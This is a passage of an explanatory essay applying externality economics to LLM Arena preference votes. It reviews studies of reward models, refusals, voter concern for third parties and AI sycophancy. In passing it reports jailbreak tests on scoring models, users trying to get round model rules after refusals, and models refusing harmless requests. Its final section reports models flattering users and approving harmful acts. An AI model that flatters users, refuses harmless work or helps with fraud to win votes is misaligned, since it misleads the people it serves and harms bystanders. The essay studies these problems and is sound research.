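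Their proof that comparisons cannot always recover average utility uses another pair of worlds. In one, half the voters value an answer 3 points above the alternative and half value it 1 point below, for an average of +1. In the other, half value it 1 point above and half 3 points below, for an average of −1. The votes split evenly in both worlds. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) examines how large the loss can be when companies train models on pooled comparisons. In the worst case, standard methods give the users themselves only a fraction of the average satisfaction that was available.

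Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate their result with an AI adviser for students applying to college. Most of the students who rate it are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings therefore removes information that poorer students need to afford college. The poorer students rated the answers too but were outvoted, whereas the waiter has no vote on the complaint at all. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting every vote equally limits how far one person with extreme preferences can push the result.

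They also devised a method for detecting hidden context, which estimates a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, some judging answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They had another AI model relabel half of the data so that the prompt would not reveal which of the two a label judged. They then trained scoring models and tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick an AI into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both. The new method found more disagreement in the mixed data than in either part, and one version, which lowered the scores of answers with a wide spread, reduced the 25% to 13%.

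That remedy required comparisons that were explicitly about harm. Arena asks all its voters which answer they prefer. If they all overlooked a harm, their votes would contain no disagreement for the method to find.

Recording how strongly each voter feels would solve part of the problem. Given a numerical value from every voter, an analyst could calculate the true average and distinguish the two evenly split worlds. But the diner would report that the sharper draft was worth £3 more to him, and the average would still leave out the waiter's £50.

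## How far does the comparison with externalities in markets hold?

Economists call a cost like the waiter's £50 an externality, because it falls on someone outside a deal and is left out of its price. They have argued about such costs for a century and proposed several remedies. But a vote is not a sale, so some of their reasoning does not apply to it.

### Private and social product

Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) distinguishes two measures of what an investment yields. Its private net product is the part that goes to the investor. Its social net product is the total yield to everyone, minus losses to other people. Investors consider only the private product, so they invest too much in activities where it exceeds the social product and too little where it falls short.

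Arena most resembles the case in which a person provides a paid service to a second person and incidentally helps or hurts others. Nobody can collect payment from the people it helps or compensation for those it hurts. Pigou's examples include a landowner whose game preserve sends rabbits onto the next farm, a factory that spoils a residential district, and the sale of alcohol, which makes extra work for police and prisons.

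Pigou saw that the buyer and seller can't close this gap by rewriting their contract, because the loss falls on someone who isn't a party to it. He thought the state could close the gap with taxes and subsidies. Britain already charged motorists a petrol duty and a licence tax and spent the proceeds on the roads their cars wore out.

### One sale

Suppose a workshop can make a varnished chair for £6, and a customer would pay up to £10 for it. The varnish fumes ruin £5 worth of washing on a neighbour's line. At a price of £8, the customer and the workshop each gain £2. The neighbour loses £5, so the three together are £1 worse off. Any other price between £6 and £10 would change only how the customer and the workshop divide their £4 gain, and neither has a reason to call off the sale.

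A tax of £5 on each chair, equal to the damage, would raise the workshop's costs to £11. The customer won't pay that much, so the sale would not happen. If the fumes did only £3 of damage, a £3 tax would raise the costs to £9, and the sale would go ahead. That is the right result, because the three people together would be £1 better off with the chair than without it.

Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) complained in *Externality* that economists relied heavily on the concept without defining it rigorously. By their definition, an externality exists when one person's satisfaction depends on an activity that someone else controls. They call an externality "Pareto-relevant" if the activity could be changed to make the affected person better off without making the person in control worse off.

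The damage to the neighbour's washing is an externality whether it comes to £5 or £3. At £5 it is Pareto-relevant, because the neighbour could pay the customer and the workshop £4.50 between them to drop the sale, leaving all three better off. At £3 it is not, because the neighbour would offer at most £3, and the customer and the workshop would want at least the £4 they were giving up. The economics blog Knowledge Problem concludes from this that only some externalities should matter for policy.

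### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) rejected the usual advice drawn from Pigou, which was to tax the business that does the damage, make it pay compensation or move it elsewhere. He thought these measures did not usually have desirable results.

One of Coase's reasons was that preventing such harm to one party harms another: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." Saving the neighbour's washing costs the customer and the workshop £4. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) quotes more of the passage, including his conclusion that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm".

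His other reason was that the people involved might settle the matter themselves. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops, which sell for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he pays that $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, which he gives up if he keeps it. Either way the steer costs the rancher $3, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than that to him, and the herd is the same size whether or not he is liable.

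The same is true of the chair, which goes unvarnished whether or not the workshop has to compensate the neighbour. If it does, the £4 the sale yields can't cover the £5 the workshop would owe. If it doesn't, the neighbour can offer the workshop between £4 and £5 to stop the sale.

This argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists were attracted to the first four sections of Coase's article, which fill seven and a half of its 44 pages, and took less interest in the rest, including his account of what happens when bargaining is expensive.

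### From the sale to the vote

| Sale of the chair | Battle on Arena | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Voter | Good: each picks what suits them |
| Chair | Answer | Good, but the voter pays nothing for it |
| Workshop | Company whose model wrote the answer | Partial: it gains rating points, not money |
| Neighbour | Third party | Good: neither has a say |
| Price | Rating | Poor: a rating leaves out the seller's costs |

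In both cases, two parties make a decision that affects a third without consulting him. The customer and the diner both act on the quantity u from the earlier model, while the total gain or loss depends on w.

Pigou's remark about contracts also applies here. Companies can make answers clearer or more polite, and Arena can correct for which side of the screen an answer appeared on. These changes improve the dealings between voters and companies, but the waiter still has no part in those dealings.

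### What the votes are worth in dollars

The economist El Hadi Caoui takes the comparison with a market literally in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft dated December 2025. He treats Arena's voters as consumers and uses their votes to estimate consumer surplus, the value that customers get beyond what they pay (£2 for the chair at £8).

Caoui studies the English-language battles in a set of 241,768 from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. He first estimates how much satisfaction, or utility, voters get from an answer. He assumes that utility depends on the answer's length, formatting, readability and tone, and on the abilities of the AI that wrote it, measured for example by its scores on standard tests. How much each feature counts varies with the prompt and the voter. The voter chooses the answer with the higher utility, but if neither reaches a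 minimum level she votes "both are bad". That option gives Caoui's scale a zero point, which Arena's ratings lack.

Caoui then turns from battles to the market. His consumers choose among 11 leading models in July 2024 and 22 in July 2025. Their prompts follow the mix of topics that OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations. Since people choose a model before they see its answer, he assumes they know what each model's answers are typically like. The surplus is the utility they can expect from the best available model.

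Some people switch between models and others stick to one company, so Caoui calculates both extremes. If consumers pick the best model for every prompt, average surplus rises from 4.60 units to 6.35, or 38%. If each consumer stays with a single company, it rises from 3.38 to 5.21, or 54%. He attributes about 60% of the gain to more capable models and the rest to changes in style, including tone, formatting and length.

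To turn these units into money, he uses a survey estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that the average American user got $98 of value a month from language models in 2024. A rise of 38% is then worth $37.40 per user per month, and a rise of 54% is worth $52.90.

The dollar figures are less certain than the direction of the change. They assume that 38% more units are worth 38% more money, and that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set. The calculation also counts any increase in options as a gain. Doubling the number of equally good models adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 units, so the wider choice alone could account for a sizeable part of the 1.75-unit rise in the first case. Caoui warns that Arena attracts researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may be unusually sensitive to quality, and that his estimates of the gains from better models may therefore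 be upper bounds.

The surplus calculation leaves out harm to others. The paper's review of earlier research mentions that people who adopt language models visit smaller websites less, and that employers have hired fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but the surplus includes neither effect. Caoui thinks his estimates probably understate the full benefit, because they cover only text chats and people increasingly use language models inside other software.

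A study of consumer demand can reasonably leave out harm to third parties, since consumer surplus covers only what consumers gain. But if that harm had grown by $60 per user per month over the same year, the extra loss to everyone else would have exceeded the gain to users, and the estimate from the votes would still have been $37 to $53.

### Alignment with the user and with society

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the idea of an externality to AI systems in general. They call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whether or not it imposes externalities on others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society as a whole, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

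By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though they note that different entities could fill these roles. On Arena, a company creates the model and the voter tells it what to do. If the voter counts as the operator, her vote is a rough measure of direct alignment, and a model can do very well on it by writing persuasive text for bank fraud.

Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a system to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The system infers race from names, addresses and schools and makes biased decisions anyway. They class this as a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. When he learns that it has greatly increased political polarisation, he leaves it unchanged.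 The system did what Mark wanted, so they class this as a failure of social alignment.

Both systems hurt people who do not operate them. Ted cared about those people but didn't know about the harm, while Mark knew and didn't care. The diner who complains about the waiter underestimates the harm and also discounts the part he does expect. Better information would lead someone like Ted to vote against the harmful answer, but it would not change Mark's vote.

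Korinek and Balwit think direct alignment mostly needs more robust engineering. Social alignment usually fails because an individual's goals conflict with a group's, so they think it needs social norms, laws and other outside intervention. Their ideal is a measure of welfare that includes everyone, but they concede that this is unattainable in practice and propose a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Jonker (2023) argues that current AI safety research leaves out social alignment.

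### A vote buys nothing

The customer pays £8 for the chair, so it must be worth at least £8 to her. A voter on Arena already has both answers when she votes and gives up nothing by choosing one, so her vote sets no minimum on what the answer is worth to her. Caoui therefore needed a survey to convert votes into dollar values.

Voters can also act on concern for others without giving anything up. A customer who worries about the neighbour's washing has to go without the chair, but the diner could vote for the plain draft out of sympathy for the waiter and then send the sharper one. Votes might therefore reflect more concern for other people than purchases do, in which case experiments on moral behaviour in markets would be a poor guide to how people vote.

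The waiter loses his shifts when the diner sends the complaint, so a sympathetic vote would not save them. There are no fumes unless the customer buys the chair, but the diner has both drafts even if he doesn't vote. The sale corresponds instead to the diner's deal with the company whose AI writes for him, wherever he uses it. Users often pay nothing in that deal. Caoui cites a report that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for a subscription. Pigou had paid services in mind, but the waiter's loss is the same whether or not the diner paid for the draft.

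An Arena rating is therefore more like a poll of the workshop's customers about their favourite chairs than like the price of the chair. The poll leaves out the neighbour because it covers only customers.

Some dangerous answers that win votes also harm nobody. A person might ask for a fake message from a bank only to find out which models will write one, vote for the model that did, and close the page. So even counting such votes would not measure how many people were harmed.

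The vote itself has one small external effect. Companies use Arena votes to decide which models to release, so by voting for the sharper draft, the diner makes it more likely that other people's complaints will come out sharper too. As with the jobseeker's cover letters, one person's share of the effect is tiny.

### The seller's costs are missing too

The workshop won't sell a chair for less than £6, so the price partly reflects the cost of making it, whereas a rating doesn't reflect the cost of generating an answer. Suppose model A's answers are worth 10p each to users and cost 9p to generate, while model B's are worth 9p and cost 1p. Voters who see both for free will prefer A, although A yields 1p of net value per answer and B yields 8p.

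Something similar may be happening with long answers. Caoui finds that voters favour longer answers on every kind of prompt, although those answers may also be more complete. The average answer in his data grew from about 560 tokens (the word fragments models write in) in 2024 to about 990 in 2025. Longer answers use more computing, which the voter doesn't pay for.

The chair's price had to cover the £6 it cost to make but not the £5 of damage. A vote reflects neither, so the usual remedies for externalities don't directly affect ratings. A tax or a claim for damages works by raising the seller's costs and therefore the price. If a court made xAI pay everyone whose photograph Grok had altered without consent, a subscription might become more expensive, but Arena's voters would see the same pictures and vote the same way unless the company also changed the model. An operator could deduct points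 from a rating for harm, but it would first have to find out how much harm there was.

Leaving out harm to third parties leads to too many chairs in the market, whereas on a leaderboard it can put the models in the wrong order, but only if some do more uncounted harm than others. If every model wrote equally damaging complaints, the board would still rank them correctly, even though all of them were causing waiters to lose shifts.

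### Benefits to others, and losses that cancel out

Pigou gave equal attention to benefits that nobody pays for. A lighthouse guides ships that can't easily be charged a toll, and a lamp at a private door also lights the street. He thought the most important case was scientific research, because the value of its discoveries goes mostly to the public. Private investors therefore put too little money into such things.

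Voters can also undervalue answers, because their votes leave out benefits to other people. A parent asks whether she can take a child with a rash to nursery. One answer says that it is probably fine, and the other explains that the rash may be infectious and suggests ringing a doctor first. The parent has to get to work, so suppose the first is worth £5 to her and the second £4. If the second also spares other families £3 worth of illness, it is worth £7 in all, but she still votes for the first. Ratings can therefore understate the social value of a model that regularly gives answers like the second, just as they can overstate the value of a model whose answers harm third parties.

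Some losses to third parties should not count against an answer, because someone else gains as much. If a joiner asks an AI for a cheaper way to make chairs and undercuts an older workshop, the workshop has to lower its prices, but its customers gain what it loses. Pigou called it a fallacy to treat such a loss as a cost to society.

Coase's point about reciprocity applies to the tenant's letter. If the letter works, the landlord has to pay for a new boiler, which could be counted as harm to a third party. But sparing him the expense would leave the tenant in a cold flat. Marking a model down whenever its answer cost somebody money would penalise it for writing effective letters like this one.

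It is harder to say whether the loss of visits to small websites belongs in this category. Readers gain if an AI gives them the same information faster, and that gain may offset what the websites lose. But if the websites close, future readers lose information that nobody else publishes.

### Why the people harmed can't bargain

If bargaining were free, the waiter could protect himself by paying the diner. The sharper draft is worth £3 more to the diner than the plain one, after allowing for his sympathy for the waiter, but sending it will cost the waiter £50. The waiter could offer the diner £10 to send the plain draft, and both would be better off.

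But the waiter doesn't know that the draft exists. Coase writes that to make a bargain, people must find out whom to deal with, tell that person they want to deal and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that the other side keeps to it. The waiter can't take even the first step until the manager cuts his shifts, and by then it is too late to bargain.

The buyer of the used car doesn't yet know that she will buy it, and the employee may never learn that her manager asked an AI about her mood, so neither knows there is anything to negotiate.

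Recruiters know that applicants use AI to write their letters, but each recruiter would have to negotiate with thousands of applicants and pay them not to. Too little money is at stake in any one letter to justify negotiating over it. Recruiters also could not enforce the agreements, because an applicant could take the money, use AI anyway and send a letter that looked like their own writing.

The women whose photographs Grok altered could sometimes see who had asked for the pictures, but usually only after Grok had posted them. Even with advance warning, they could have bargained only by paying strangers to leave their photographs alone. Coase noticed that a rancher might similarly threaten to keep a bigger herd so that the farmer would pay him more to reduce it. He thought such threats would not affect the size of the herd in the long run. But cattle cost money, while a request to Grok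 cost almost nothing, so anyone could have threatened to make a picture, including people who wanted only the payment.

Coase accepted that when bargaining is expensive, people's initial legal rights affect the outcome, because the parties can't easily trade them. He discussed two substitutes for bargaining. The government can make rules, which may be the practical choice when smoke affects a vast number of people. Or a single firm can take over the activities on both sides and decide between them, as the owner of a large estate can decide where cattle graze and where crops grow.

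X's decision in January to stop its Grok account from making revealing pictures of real people resembles the second solution, since one company decided a matter that thousands of women could never have settled by bargaining. But Coase's landowner has a reason to choose well, because he loses money if the cattle eat his own crops. X bore the women's losses only to the extent that regulators and courts could make it pay for them.

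## Do voters mark an answer down when it would hurt someone else?

Coase's landowner protects his crops from his own cattle because he would pay for the damage. The diner won't pay for the waiter's lost shifts, but he may still not want to cause them. People return lost wallets and turn down work they think is wrong, and they could apply the same scruples when they vote on Arena. If enough voters rejected answers that would hurt someone else, the ratings would reflect harm to third parties.

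In the small model, this objection concerns λ, the weight a voter gives to the harm she perceives. The diner gave the waiter's money a fifth of the weight of his own, but that number was an assumption. If real voters had a λ close to 1, ratings would leave out only the harm they failed to foresee.

### Two ways of caring about the waiter

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's suffering makes him feel worse. He acts from commitment when he does what he thinks is right even though he expects another available choice to leave him better off. In Sen's example, someone who feels sick on learning of torture has sympathy with the victims, while someone who feels no worse but thinks it wrong and is ready to help stop it is acting from commitment.

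A diner who sympathizes with the waiter likes the sharper draft less when he imagines the waiter reading it. If he votes for the plain draft, he is still choosing the answer that satisfies him more, because his satisfaction depends partly on the waiter's interests.

A committed diner knows he would get more out of the sharper draft, but he votes for the plain one because the sharper draft's charge of contempt is unfair. His vote no longer reflects only his own satisfaction. If many people voted like this, the ratings would measure satisfaction less accurately, though they might be a better measure of social value.

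Arena's instructions leave more room for sympathy than for commitment. A voter deciding which answer best fits her needs can let her feelings about other people affect what she needs, but she would have to stretch the question to vote against an answer that suits her better. The committed diner could follow the instructions literally by voting for the sharper draft, and then send the plain one.

In "Rational Fools", Sen criticised economists for using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare and choices, as if the three could never differ. His rational fool is someone for whom they never do. A similar assumption underlies descriptions of Arena that treat the same vote as evidence of satisfaction, judgement and usefulness.

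John Harsanyi drew a related distinction in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). A person's subjective preferences are the ones he actually has, whatever their basis, and may include concern for other people. His ethical preferences are the ones he would have if he judged impartially, as though he had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Harsanyi thought people judge this way only when they make a special effort.

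The diner could make that effort by supposing that he had an even chance of being himself or the waiter. As himself he would gain £5 from the sharper draft, and as the waiter he would, by his own estimate, lose £10, so he would choose the plain draft. This is equivalent to setting λ to 1. His subjective preference, which is the kind Arena asks for, still favours the sharper draft by £3.

Neither distinction determines how much people care in practice, for which economists have had to run experiments.

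### What buyers and sellers do when they know who gets hurt

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people in Germany choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the researchers paid to keep the ones that participants saved. People who decided alone could either take €10 and have the mouse killed or take nothing and save it. About 46% took the money.

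Other participants traded as buyers and sellers. Each seller had charge of a mouse, and if he and a buyer agreed on a price, they divided €20 and the mouse died. With one buyer and one seller, about 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, about 76% did.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) disputed this in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* They found the same gap between people who decided alone and people who traded, but it disappeared when those deciding alone made the decision repeatedly, as the traders had. Whichever explanation is right, just over half of the people who decided alone gave up €10 to save a mouse, and most sellers in the markets did not.

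In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) studied a laboratory market closer to ordinary shopping. Sellers could offer two versions of a product that were equally useful to the buyer. One cost nothing to make but took 60 units of money from a third participant who had no part in the trade, while the other cost 10 units to make and hurt nobody.

Buyers gave some weight to the third participant's losses, but less than to their own. In Switzerland the harmless version kept about 45% of the market, although it cost more and was no better for buyers. Others bought the harmful version to save 10 units, which they would not have done if they had counted his losses as fully as their own. In China the harmless version's share was about 16%, although Swiss and Chinese participants showed similar concern for others in decisions made outside the market.

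These choices give a rough idea of λ. If sellers passed on the full 10 units in the price, buyers who chose the harmful version gave each unit of the other person's loss less than a sixth of the weight they gave their own, and those who chose the harmless version gave it a sixth or more. The buyers differed widely, but most trades still imposed a loss of 60 units on someone to save much less.

Everybody in these experiments knew what the harm was, how large it was and who would suffer it. The diner knows only who would suffer and has to guess the rest, so it is easier to take others into account in the laboratory than on Arena. On the other hand, the Swiss buyers had to pay to avoid the harm, while voting is free. The experiments are good evidence that people give some weight to outsiders and that many give them less than full weight, but we can't use them to set a value of λ for voters.

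### How Arena's voters treated refusals

The best evidence from Arena itself comes from battles in which a model declined to help. A refusal gives the voter little or nothing and sometimes protects someone else, so a vote for it could reflect concern for others.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena battles in which the user sent only one message. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a language model to label the rest. He classed a refusal as ethical if the model declined on grounds of safety, law or morality, and as technical if it declined because it couldn't do the task, as when someone asks for the current gold price and the model has no access to live data. He also labelled disclaimers, where the model mentions a concern or limitation but attempts the task anyway.

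| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The 8% includes battles in which both models refused. When an ethical refusal was paired with a normal answer, it won only 4% of the time. The 4% figure is more informative because both answers responded to the same prompt, so the voter could see what the refusal had withheld from her. It is also close to the one in twenty voters who sided with model B in the example of 1,000 battles.

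The classifier's labels matched Pasch's own on 88% of the answers he set aside to test it. Some of the 2,655 ethical refusals are therefore probably mislabeled ordinary answers, which would make refusals look slightly more popular than they were.

Voters disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones. Technical refusals won 13% of their battles against normal answers. Pasch estimated that refusing on ethical grounds lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and refusing on technical grounds by 21, after adjusting for the models involved, the length of both answers and how closely they followed the prompt. The person asking gets no help from either kind of refusal, so if voters gave much credit for protecting other people, they might have disliked ethical refusals less than technical ones.

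The comparison is imperfect, though. A model that answers the question about gold without live data may have made up the price, so its answer is worth little more than the refusal, but a model that writes the message another model declined to write has given the voter what she asked for.

A low win rate for ethical refusals also doesn't prove that voters are callous. Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about subjects such as violence, hate and crime. The tool did not flag 70% of them, and many of those were requests for harmless jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game. A voter who rejects a refusal to write a harmless joke has not ignored anyone's interests, because the joke would not have hurt anyone.

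Voters penalize ethical disclaimers less than refusals. An answer with a disclaimer still does the task, but such answers won only 27% of their battles against normal answers. They won 38% overall, more than normal answers did, probably because they sometimes faced a model that had refused outright. Voters seem to tolerate a warning when they also get what they wanted.

### Did voters forgive refusals that protected someone?

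If voters care about harm, they should be more forgiving when a refusal prevents it, and at first sight they were. Ethical refusals won 11% of 796 battles on flagged prompts and 7% of 1,859 on unflagged ones, a difference too large to be chance. On prompts flagged as illicit, which ask about illegal activity, refusals won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%. On prompts flagged as hateful they won 17%, but that is only seven of 41 battles.

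Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when they see a good reason for it. That may be so, but the same figures could arise if voters treated every refusal alike. The more dangerous a request looks, the more likely both models are to refuse it. The voter then compares two refusals. Many such battles end in a tie, but one refusal may win because it is longer or politer. Refusals would win more often on flagged prompts simply because they were paired with fewer real answers.

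We can check this explanation against the published rates. Suppose that, whatever the prompt, a refusal facing a real answer wins 4% of the time, loses 63% and ties 33%. Suppose also that when both models refuse, they tie 60% of the time and each wins 20%. Then kinds of prompt differ only in how often the other model also refuses.

| Prompts that drew an ethical refusal | Assumed share of opponents that also refuse | Predicted won / lost / tied | Observed won / lost / tied |
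|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 19% | 7 / 55 / 38 | 7 / 55 / 38 |
| Flagged | 44% | 11 / 44 / 45 | 11 / 43 / 45 |
| Flagged as illicit | 69% | 15 / 33 / 52 | 15 / 34 / 51 |

Every prediction is within about a point of the observed rate. This fit is only weak evidence for the explanation, since only the 4% comes from the data and the other numbers were chosen to fit. But it means the published rates don't establish that voters gave any credit for protecting others. To find out whether they did, someone would have to compare flagged and unflagged prompts using only the battles in which one model refused and the other answered.

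Another difficulty is that the categories describe the subject of a prompt, not who would get hurt. The moderation tool looks for self-harm as well as violence, and a request about illegal drugs may endanger only the person asking. A voter who is glad that a model talked her out of something dangerous is looking after herself. Refusals won 5% on violent prompts, where a victim might be easiest to imagine. That was less than on unflagged prompts, although violent prompts include stories and games.

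The results by category may also contain an error. Illicit prompts have the same rates as illicit prompts involving violence, and violent prompts have the same rates as sexual ones, even though the numbers of battles are quite different.

Win rates varied with how the model phrased its refusal. Among ethical refusals, an increase in length of one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers typically vary) went with a 9-point higher win rate, more than twice the gap between flagged and unflagged prompts. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better. A voter who prefers a long refusal to a short one may appreciate the explanation or find useful information in it, without thinking about third parties.

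Pasch's study also offers little evidence about most of the harms in the earlier examples, because few models would refuse to write the diner's complaint, the employer's warm reference or the jobseeker's cover letters. In those battles the voter chooses between two answers that both do what she asked, and the record doesn't show whether one is more considerate of other people.

### Votes since 2024

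The models in Pasch's data all date from before 2025, and the models that have replaced them may refuse different requests or refuse more tactfully. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025 would support a better test, because they record "tie" and "both bad" separately. A voter who got two refusals could choose "tie" if they thought both were right, or "both bad" if both annoyed them.

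Nobody appears to have published such a test, either on those votes or on any from 2026. LMArena's own study of the release covers the kinds of prompts people send, their languages and the order of their votes. Using votes from 2024 and 2025, Caoui estimated that voters prefer a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly dislike negative or tentative answers. Those preferences work against an answer that raises a doubt on somebody else's behalf, such as one that asks the brother what he knows about his sister's circumstances.

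A future analysis will also need to account for the battles that Arena now inserts into one-to-one chats, where a person who sees two refusals can't vote for a tie.

### Who asks for the risky answers

The market experiments assigned people roles, so the buyers who had to decide about a stranger's loss were a fair sample of the participants. On Arena, people choose their own prompts, so the person who votes on a forged bank message is the one who asked for it.

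In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) fit an economic model to votes from the site. In it, voters first decide whether to send a safe or a risky prompt, knowing that an AI model may refuse, and then decide which AI model gives the better answer. They find that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares than open-source models, but also refuse more. These refusals leave room for weaker open-source models to compete for people with risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market might become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones.

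Likewise, a model on a leaderboard loses votes by refusing only when its opponent answers, so if all models declined the same requests, none would lose rating points for doing so.

The choice of prompts also hides much of people's concern. A manager who thinks it wrong to guess at an employee's health never pastes her emails into the site, so the battle never takes place and he never votes against a model for being willing to guess. The managers who do vote are those who saw nothing wrong with asking. The average λ in the battles that matter could therefore be low even if average concern in the population is high.

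Kireyev's study of chat logs gives some evidence about such people. He compared conversations in which the same model refused some prompts and answered nearly identical ones, and checked whether the user sent another message. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely. The raw gaps between refused and answered conversations were often much larger, because people with risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the response. For Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 when he compared near-identical prompts.

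In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue the conversation, though the estimate is uncertain and there may be no effect. Of the messages these users sent after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. About 17% tried to get round the model's rules, compared with under 5% after an answer. These conversations came from a deliberately risky sample with many repeat users, some of whom were probably testing the model. The sample represents the public poorly, but it may better represent the people who vote when a model has just refused to do something harmful.

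### Does it matter why someone asks?

Researchers can avoid this self-selection by assigning the motives themselves. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot answers each, and gave them a motive to adopt for each question. One question was which documents are needed to verify someone's identity, and the participant played either a notary preparing for an appointment or someone planning to impersonate another person. Another was how to gather someone's family history, and the participant played either a genealogist with a client or a blackmailer.

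The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full help, with three kinds in between: a refusal with reasons, an offer of information on a safer topic, and a vague answer that sounded cooperative but gave no practical detail. Half of the participants got full help when their motive was harmless and one of the other kinds of answer when it was harmful. The other half got the reverse.

Participants preferred full answers whatever their motive. Motive explained at most 2.3% of the variation in any rating, and about 0.1% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found an answer. The kind of answer mattered far more. Zheng and colleagues concluded that companies would do better to write thoughtful refusals than to concentrate on detecting intent. Of the answers that withheld something, participants liked the vague one best.

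That makes the motive look irrelevant, but their figures show more concern for others than this suggests. Zheng and colleagues report that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to a refusal than people with a harmless one. They base this on individual terms in a regression, a statistical model that separates the effects of several factors, in this case the answer, the motive, and whether the two matched. The answer and the motive together determine whether they matched, so the terms can't be interpreted one at a time. Added together, the terms reproduce the averages that the researchers report elsewhere and imply the following ratings of ethical appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 7.

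| Answer | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Vague answer | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Refusal with reasons | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Offer of a safer topic | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Flat refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

People rated a flat refusal about a point higher when it stopped a would-be impersonator or blackmailer than when it frustrated a notary or a genealogist, and they were about two-thirds of a point more satisfied with it. So they did take some account of the victim. But even on the ethics question, the full answer to someone with a harmful motive scored 1.7 points above the flat refusal. In a vote between the two, most of these people would probably have chosen the full answer.

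They may have had good reason to. The researchers had screened every answer to make sure it contained nothing harmful, and a list of identity documents would not help an impostor much. The participants were also playing roles, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in them. Someone who pretends to be a blackmailer for a few minutes does not have a blackmailer's reasons or a real victim to think about.

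### What a vote can carry

A voter can dislike an answer because it would hurt someone else, or reject it on principle, and that vote lowers the model's rating a little. A vote can therefore record more than the voter's own satisfaction. It can register the voter's concern about harm, but never the harm itself.

That holds even for a voter who isn't at all selfish. With λ at 1, the diner votes for the plain draft because he expects £10 of harm. But if he thought there was only a one-in-twenty chance that the manager would act on the complaint, he would expect £2.50 of harm and vote for the sharper draft, even though the waiter would still lose £50.

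## What do experiments find when the rating and another person's interest conflict?

To show that a rating rises while someone else loses, an experiment has to measure both. The Arena votes on refusals record which answers people preferred but not what happened to anyone, and the market experiments measured a stranger's loss but had no AI to rate. Studies of flattering advice come closer because they measure both what people think of an AI's answers and what they now intend to do about the person they have quarrelled with.

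### How often models side with the user

Researchers call an AI model sycophantic if it agrees with, flatters or validates its users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported experiments on the effects of sycophancy in a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026 under the same title, with an additional experiment (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

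The researchers first measured how often 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, approved of something the user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another AI model labelled the answers, and the researchers counted only those that clearly approved or clearly did not.

The first set held 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers (Reddit users and newspaper-style columnists) approved 39% of the time, and the models approved far more often. The second set held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found the writer at fault in all of them, but the models sided with the writer in 51%. The third set held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved of 47%.

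Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. The three gaps they report are 48, 51 and 47, which average about 49, so the figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The human rate on the forum posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, and the study gives no human rate for the harmful acts.

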